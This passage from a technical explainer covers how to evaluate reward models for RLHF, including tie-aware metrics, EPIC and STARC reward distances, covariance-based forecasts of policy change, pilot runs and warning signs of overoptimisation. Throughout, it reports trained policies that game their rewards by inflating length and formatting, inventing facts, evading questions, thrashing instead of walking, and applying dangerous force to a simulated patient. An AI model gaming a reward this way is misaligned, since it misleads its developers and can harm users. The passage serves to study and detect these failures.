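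They replace accuracy with two measures. Let $u$ be a response's true quality, which takes only whole-number levels, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap that counts as a tie:

$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(\hat r(a) > \hat r(b) + \varepsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big),$$
$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)| \le \varepsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big).$$

Suppose each score equals the quality level plus an error spread evenly between −½ and ½. The errors are too small to put a worse response above a better one, so at $\varepsilon = 0$ discriminative ability is perfect, but specificity is zero. Increasing the tolerance to $\varepsilon$ raises specificity to $\varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)$ but lowers discriminative ability on adjacent levels to $1-\varepsilon^2/2$. The average of the two never exceeds 5/6. If there are only two quality levels, 0 and 1, separating the scores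 at ½ makes both perfect.

The same model suggests why these gaps do more damage later in training. When half of the policy's responses are good and half are bad, the reward variance is 1/3, and a quarter of it comes from gaps between equally good responses. Once every response is good, the variance is 1/12, and all of it comes from such gaps. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the advantages keep the same overall size even when they reflect only these errors.

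The right cut-offs are unknown in practice, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them. They score each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units, and use the variation to judge which scores are probably equivalent. They then group the responses with those scores and replace each score with its group's rank. This adds about 15% to GRPO's running time.

One test used reward models trained on comparisons of which 80% favoured correct instruction-following and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained on the raw scores hedged excessively and followed instructions less well. Grouping the scores limited the hedging and preserved instruction-following.

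They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four public reward models and two KL penalties, and tested it on instruction-following and two sets of maths problems. Grouped scores did better than raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the researchers count none as significantly worse. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold with three runs per condition, though ten improvements and no clear losses would be unlikely by chance. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on the harder maths problems fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run on grouped scores collapsed. Even this large drop didn't count as significant, because the runs differed so much. Some runs on raw scores failed in the same way.

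Grouping also reduces accuracy. On the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, it raised specificity for all four reward models but lowered the benchmark's own score for all four, in one case from 67.7 to 45.1. If every sampled response falls into one group, the reward variance is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This is appropriate when the responses are equally good, but groups that are too wide also erase useful differences. Viswanathan and colleagues chose the group widths separately for different reward models, using only 13 handwritten prompts.

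## Testing a reward model on the policy it will train

Accuracy and reward variance are quick to measure, but neither shows what a particular policy will do after training. Other checks come closer but take more resources. The least demanding compares the learned reward with a known true one and requires no training. A more informative check uses samples from the current policy to forecast how its behaviour will change. The most demanding checks involve training a policy and having people judge the result.

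### Distances between rewards

In a simulation or benchmark, the developer may know the true reward and can compare the learned reward with it, but simply subtracting one from the other is misleading. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the best policy. Multiplying a reward by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two rewards that are nearly equal everywhere but favour opposite behaviour.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose the *EPIC distance* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes harmless differences before comparing two rewards. One harmless difference is potential shaping, such as the robot's extra point for every step towards its goal. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ is any function of the state.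 For the robot, $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal. EPIC replaces each reward with

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $A$, $S$ and $S'$ are a random action and two random states. If shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first term, the next term in the formula subtracts $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the one after it adds $\Phi(s)$ back. What remains involves only the average of $\Phi$, and it also cancels.

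EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Correlation ignores scale, so the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. In single-turn chat, the corresponding check is to subtract each prompt's average score from both rewards and correlate what remains. If noise is normally distributed, as assumed earlier, a reward model with 75% accuracy is 0.38 away from the true reward.

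Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the learned reward and $\pi^*$ the best for the true one,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\|r^*\|}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(\hat r, r^*),$$

where $\|r^*\|$ measures the overall size of the true reward. $K$ measures coverage: neither policy may make any transition more than $K$ times as common as it is in the sample. The bound also holds in a new environment, provided that the sample covers what the policies do there. But it is loose. Even with $K = 1$, it gives no information above a distance of 1/8, because the two policies' total rewards can't then differ by more than $2\|r^*\|/(1-\gamma)$ anyway.

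They tested the distance in a simulated maze, where an agent had to get round a wall to reach a target. The table gives the distance of several rewards from the true one, measured on random behaviour and on a mixture of random and expert behaviour. The last column gives the true reward earned by new policies trained on each reward.

| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, mixed behaviour | True reward of the policy |
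|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Fitted to demonstrations, using states | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Fitted to demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Deliberate trap | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The distances separated the learned rewards that worked from those that didn't, both before and after the researchers moved the wall. But the measure can fail, as it did with the trap, a reward that equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the target. Random behaviour rarely reached that spot, so the trap's measured distance from the true reward was smaller than that of two rewards that trained good policies.

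A reward function's distance from the true reward predicts policy performance less well when all the candidates are fairly close to the true reward. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a language model wrote reward functions for simulated robots and revised them after seeing the trained policies. On ten manipulation tasks, the average distance from the built-in reward was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. The correlation between distance and policy score was −0.08 on those tasks and 0.08 on four other control tasks.

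EPIC also counts some differences that are harmless in a particular environment, such as whether X or Y gets the 4 points in the earlier example of two equally likely results. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that ignores such differences. One version starts by replacing each reward with

$$c(r)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[r(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big],$$

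where $S'$ is the next state that the environment produces, and $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from $s$ under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. Averaging over next states merges the two versions of the X-and-Y reward, and the $V$ terms cancel any shaping. The method then divides each reward by its size and measures the distance between them.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also limits regret from both sides. Suppose the learned reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Then

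$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\, d(\hat r, r^*),$$

and for some such pair of policies, the loss is at least a smaller constant $L$ times the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. EPIC has no equivalent guarantee because its bound depends on the size of the reward, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same total.

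Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. Estimating the distance is harder in larger environments. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself and estimated the distance at 0.90, although the actual distance was 0 and the maximum is 2. The estimates still put the rewards in the expected order. A STARC distance also applies to only one environment, so a reward that looks equivalent in training may behave differently after deployment.

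Measuring a learned reward's error with either distance requires the true reward, which nobody knows when training from human feedback. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances for datasets that contain the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest substituting a reward model trained on a large set of human judgements. If the substitute is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward, an EPIC distance measured from it is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, but the developer can't measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the true reward. Developers can also check whether several learned rewards are close to one another, though models trained on the same comparisons can share the same mistake.

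### Why covariance predicts behaviour

Developers often need to know what will change if they replace one reward model with another. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (November 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues show how to estimate this from samples of the current policy.

Let $f(y)$ be any measurable property of a response, such as its number of list items. Suppose a small training step multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(\eta\, r(y))$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the results to sum to one. The new average of $f$ is

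$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f e^{\eta r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta r}]} \;\approx\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[f] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}[f r]}{1 + \eta\,\mathbb{E}[r]} \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[f] + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[fr] - \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[r]\big).$$

The last bracket is the covariance of $f$ and $r$, so a behaviour becomes more common when the responses that show it tend to score above the average for their prompt. If $\Delta r$ is the new score minus the old one, replacing the reward model changes the effect of the step by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, \Delta r)$.

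The KL-penalised objective leads to the same formula. If the policy is already optimal for the old reward, the optimal policy for the new one multiplies each probability by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, so $1/\beta$ takes the place of $\eta$. In both cases,

$$\text{change in the average of } f \;\approx\; \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f, \Delta r \mid x)\big].$$

Early in training, $\kappa$ is roughly the step size times the number of steps, and at the KL optimum it is $1/\beta$. Because $\kappa$ is always positive, a developer can predict the direction of a change without knowing its value. The developer calculates the covariance within each prompt because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores does not affect the policy.

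### An example with four responses

Suppose a developer retrains a reward model to stop it favouring lists. The current policy gives four equally likely answers to a prompt, and a stronger judge has rated them.

| Answer | List items | Words | Judge's rating | Old score | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 300 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| B | 2 | 150 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | +0.1 |
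| C | 4 | 150 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| D | 6 | 200 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | −0.4 |

The average answer has 3 list items and the average change in score is zero, so the covariance between them is

$$\tfrac14\big[(-3)(0.4) + (-1)(0.1) + (1)(-0.1) + (3)(-0.4)\big] = -0.65.$$

The same calculation gives +10 for words and −0.075 for the judge's rating. The new model should reduce the number of list items, but it should also make answers longer and slightly worse because it raises the score most for A, a long answer that the judge rated lowest.

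These changes are relative to continuing with the old reward model. The new scores still have a covariance of 0.10 with list items, down from 0.75, so the policy would keep adding list items, but more slowly.

The approximation is accurate only for small changes. With $\kappa = 1$, the formula predicts 0.65 fewer list items, and multiplying each probability by $\exp(\Delta r)$ gives an exact fall of 0.64. With $\kappa = 10$, the formula predicts 6.5 fewer, which is impossible when the average is 3, and the exact fall is 2.88.

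### The recipe

Wang and colleagues recommend roughly the following procedure.

1. Sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy, with the same sampling settings as in training.
2. Score every response with the old and new reward models, scaled as they will be in training. For GRPO, first divide each model's scores by their standard deviation within the prompt.
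3. For each behaviour of interest, such as length, formatting or refusals, calculate its covariance with the change in score within each prompt and average the results.
4. Do the same with a stronger judge's ratings, to forecast whether quality will rise or fall.
5. Use the sign of each covariance to forecast the direction of the change. To forecast its size, use a value of $\kappa$ fitted to an earlier edit of the same system.
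6. Track the KL divergence during training, and repeat the calculation at a checkpoint.

Sampling, scoring and training the reward models took them less than 100 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 2,950 for the reinforcement learning runs.

### Fifty-four training runs

To test the forecast, Wang and colleagues made controlled edits to a reward model for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. They took responses containing headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary or a list of resources, and paired each with a copy that lacked the feature. They could raise or lower the reward model's score for each feature by changing how strongly the training labels favoured the original over the copy. They made eight edited reward models this way, plus a control retrained on unchanged labels. They then continued training six policies with each of the nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs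 of 200 steps each. They fixed every forecast before the first run.

Response length grew out of control in two of the eight edits, with 48% and 30% of responses reaching the maximum length. A rule set in advance excluded both edits from the main analysis. Each of the other six edits could change the four features, giving 24 possible changes. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign for all six policies, and all 20 signs were correct.

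By the end, the covariance forecast explained 82% of the change in headers and bold text, list markers and length. A second forecast, based on the change in how far a response's score falls when each feature is deleted, explained 50%. Both forecasts got all 20 directions right, so they differed only in the predicted size of the changes. Almost all of the difference was in length, where the covariance forecast explained 84% and the deletion forecast explained 7%. Raising the score for headers also raised the scores of the longer responses that tend to contain them, and deleting only the headers doesn't measure this effect.

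The 82% is less impressive than it sounds because it measures improvement over a forecast of no change, and the researchers fitted a separate $\kappa$ for each feature to the results. The six starting policies also differed only in their random seeds. But the exclusions didn't inflate the figure, which is 83% with all eight edits included.

In a stricter test, the researchers started from three of the policies and replaced the original reward model with one of three real upgrades, each trained on more comparisons. They reused the values of $\kappa$ from the earlier runs. The forecast got all seven stable directions right and explained 66% of the change, but the policy trained with a Llama-based reward model added 3.5 times as many headers as predicted. With GRPO in place of RLOO, the forecast got all 22 stable directions right and explained 75% of the change, again with fitted coefficients.

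The fitted values of $\kappa$ were between 41 and 49, while $1/\beta$ was 200. The policies had therefore moved only about a quarter as far as they would have at the KL optimum, so a developer can't calculate the size of a change from $\beta$ alone.

### When the forecast expires

The same formula can predict whether an edit will make reward hacking worse. Wang and colleagues used two stronger reward models as the gold reward and defined the property $f$ as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. They measured the proxy reward with the original reward model in every run so the edits were comparable.

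Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits by their effect on this gap with only two neighbouring edits in the wrong order, a Spearman correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. One edit, which lowered the score for headers and raised it for list markers, looked best early on because it narrowed the gap by 0.03 standard deviations, but it finished worst, widening the gap by 0.23. A developer who ran each edit for 30 steps instead of using the forecast, then kept the most promising, would therefore have chosen the edit that finished worst.

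The three real upgrades kept their order, which is encouraging, but this would happen by chance one time in six. The model trained on 80,000 comparisons narrowed the gap most, by 0.10 standard deviations early and 0.38 by step 200.

The reversal may come from how far the policies moved. Edits that lowered the score for headers led to the largest KL divergences and, in most cases, to large increases in the gap. In a follow-up test, policies again moved further when the header score was lowered than when it was raised by the same amount, but the gold reward didn't fall consistently as the distance grew. The covariance also changed during training. After the header score was lowered, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled by step 400 in runs with a strong KL penalty and had changed sign in runs with a weaker one. The recipe therefore includes repeating the calculation at a checkpoint.

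### Rewards that can't train a second policy

Researchers often judge a learned reward by how well the policy trained alongside it performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a reward could also train a new policy. They froze the finished reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch and measured the true reward the agent earned.

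One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and 2,000 computer-generated comparisons. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of feedback, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. With longer training, the original agents performed better, but new agents trained on the resulting rewards performed worse. The researchers tested ten learned rewards for each training length and trained five new agents on each reward.

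The comparisons suggest a reason, which McKinney and colleagues present as a hypothesis because they didn't test it separately. An agent that trained for longer between rounds soon ran well, so most of the clips showed good running and few showed the stages between bad and good. The reward only had to be accurate for what the original agent was doing at the time, but a new agent needs guidance all the way from random movement.

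A second experiment shows another cause more directly. In a grid of two rooms, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents spent nearly all their time there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes gave places there very high scores by accident. Some new agents pursued those scores and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward networks reduced the accidental high scores, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. The original agents had performed equally well with one network or five, so the difference could not be detected from their performance.

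The failure doesn't always occur. In a smaller grid, training the original agent for longer increased the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward but didn't harm new agents trained on it. Gleave and colleagues had seen a severe failure in their maze. The policies trained alongside the two rewards fitted to demonstrations earned −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the same rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7.

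This problem matters to anyone who reuses a reward model, for example to train a new base model, but not to a developer who only wants the original policy and can discard the reward model. Chat policies don't start from random behaviour, so a new policy's first responses will be closer to the finished policy's than in these experiments, but they may still differ greatly. Keeping comparisons from early in the original training and adding some from the new policy should help the reward model judge those first responses.

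### Pilot runs

A pilot run trains the policy for part of the planned time while a separate judge scores its responses at intervals. It can reveal problems that any test on a fixed set of responses would miss. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before they judge. On validation tasks, these models consistently beat versions that did not reason, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when they were used to train policies.

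The usual training charts can't reveal overoptimisation, because they show only the proxy reward and the KL divergence. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) warns that production teams often omit a separate evaluation or run one only on the final checkpoint.

Choosing the length of a pilot is difficult. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps and measured how much of the rise in proxy reward came without a matching rise in gold reward:

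$$\text{unsupported share} = 1 - \frac{\text{rise in gold reward}}{\text{rise in proxy reward}},$$

with both rewards in standard deviations. If the proxy rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the share is 40%. In one run, it was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600, so a 50-step pilot would have missed most of the problem. Across the four combinations of policy and reward model, it ended between 41% and 66%.

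A short pilot can still catch a reward model from which the policy learns nothing, or one that makes the policy collapse immediately. To choose between two reasonable candidates, the developer should run both pilots until they reach the KL divergence planned for the full run.

### Having people judge the final policy

An automatic judge can share the reward model's blind spots, particularly if the two are related. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* found that reward models rated responses from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing the finished system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

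People can notice failures that a score doesn't reflect. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of trained robots. Of 67 policies for simulated humanoids, nine earned more than 75% of the built-in reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some thrashed about instead of walking. The researchers also wrote policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place and earned a similar reward.

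In the same study, two people watched videos and rated whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple manipulation, but only 0.36 on tasks such as scratching a patient's itch. Success on those tasks depends partly on force, which is hard to see in a video. One high-scoring policy pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The exact correlations are uncertain with only two raters, but evaluators need measurements as well as videos.

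### Signs of failure during training

The most direct warning is a proxy reward that keeps rising while an independent judge's score stalls, though the judge's score may never fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the judge's score (the gold reward) levelled off around step 370 in one run, and no main run lost more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. A developer who waited for a clear decline would have kept training for no benefit.

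Growing length and heavier formatting are easier to track. Responses from a Qwen policy trained with a Llama reward model grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Longer responses aren't always worse, so it helps to check whether the judge prefers the longer of two responses to the same prompt. In this study, the gold reward rose slightly with length for Qwen policies and fell for Llama policies.

Length and formatting together accounted for at most half of the unsupported gain, so the developer also has to test the content of the responses. The researchers asked ordinary factual questions as well as questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist. Both reward models in the table had 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs.

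| Policy | Reward model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting policy) | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None (starting policy) | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Training with the Qwen reward model led both policies to make things up, while training with the Llama reward model led them to avoid answering. The first problem was visible before training, because the Qwen reward model scored invented details above honest uncertainty on the starting policies' responses. The Llama reward model showed no such preference on the starting Qwen policy's responses. It scored evasive answers above invented ones only on the trained policy's responses, so developers need to repeat these tests during training.

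Another useful check is to look at the responses whose proxy reward has risen most. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a trusted judge's rejection rate for all responses with its rejection rate for those that now score higher than before training. If the judge rejects 20% of all responses but 35% of those whose reward rose, training is favouring responses that the judge rejects.

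If the KL divergence goes beyond the range covered by earlier tests, those tests may no longer apply. This is a good reason to pause training, sample from the current policy, and repeat the forecast and the human comparisons. It doesn't prove that the policy has become worse, as Wang and colleagues' follow-up experiment showed.
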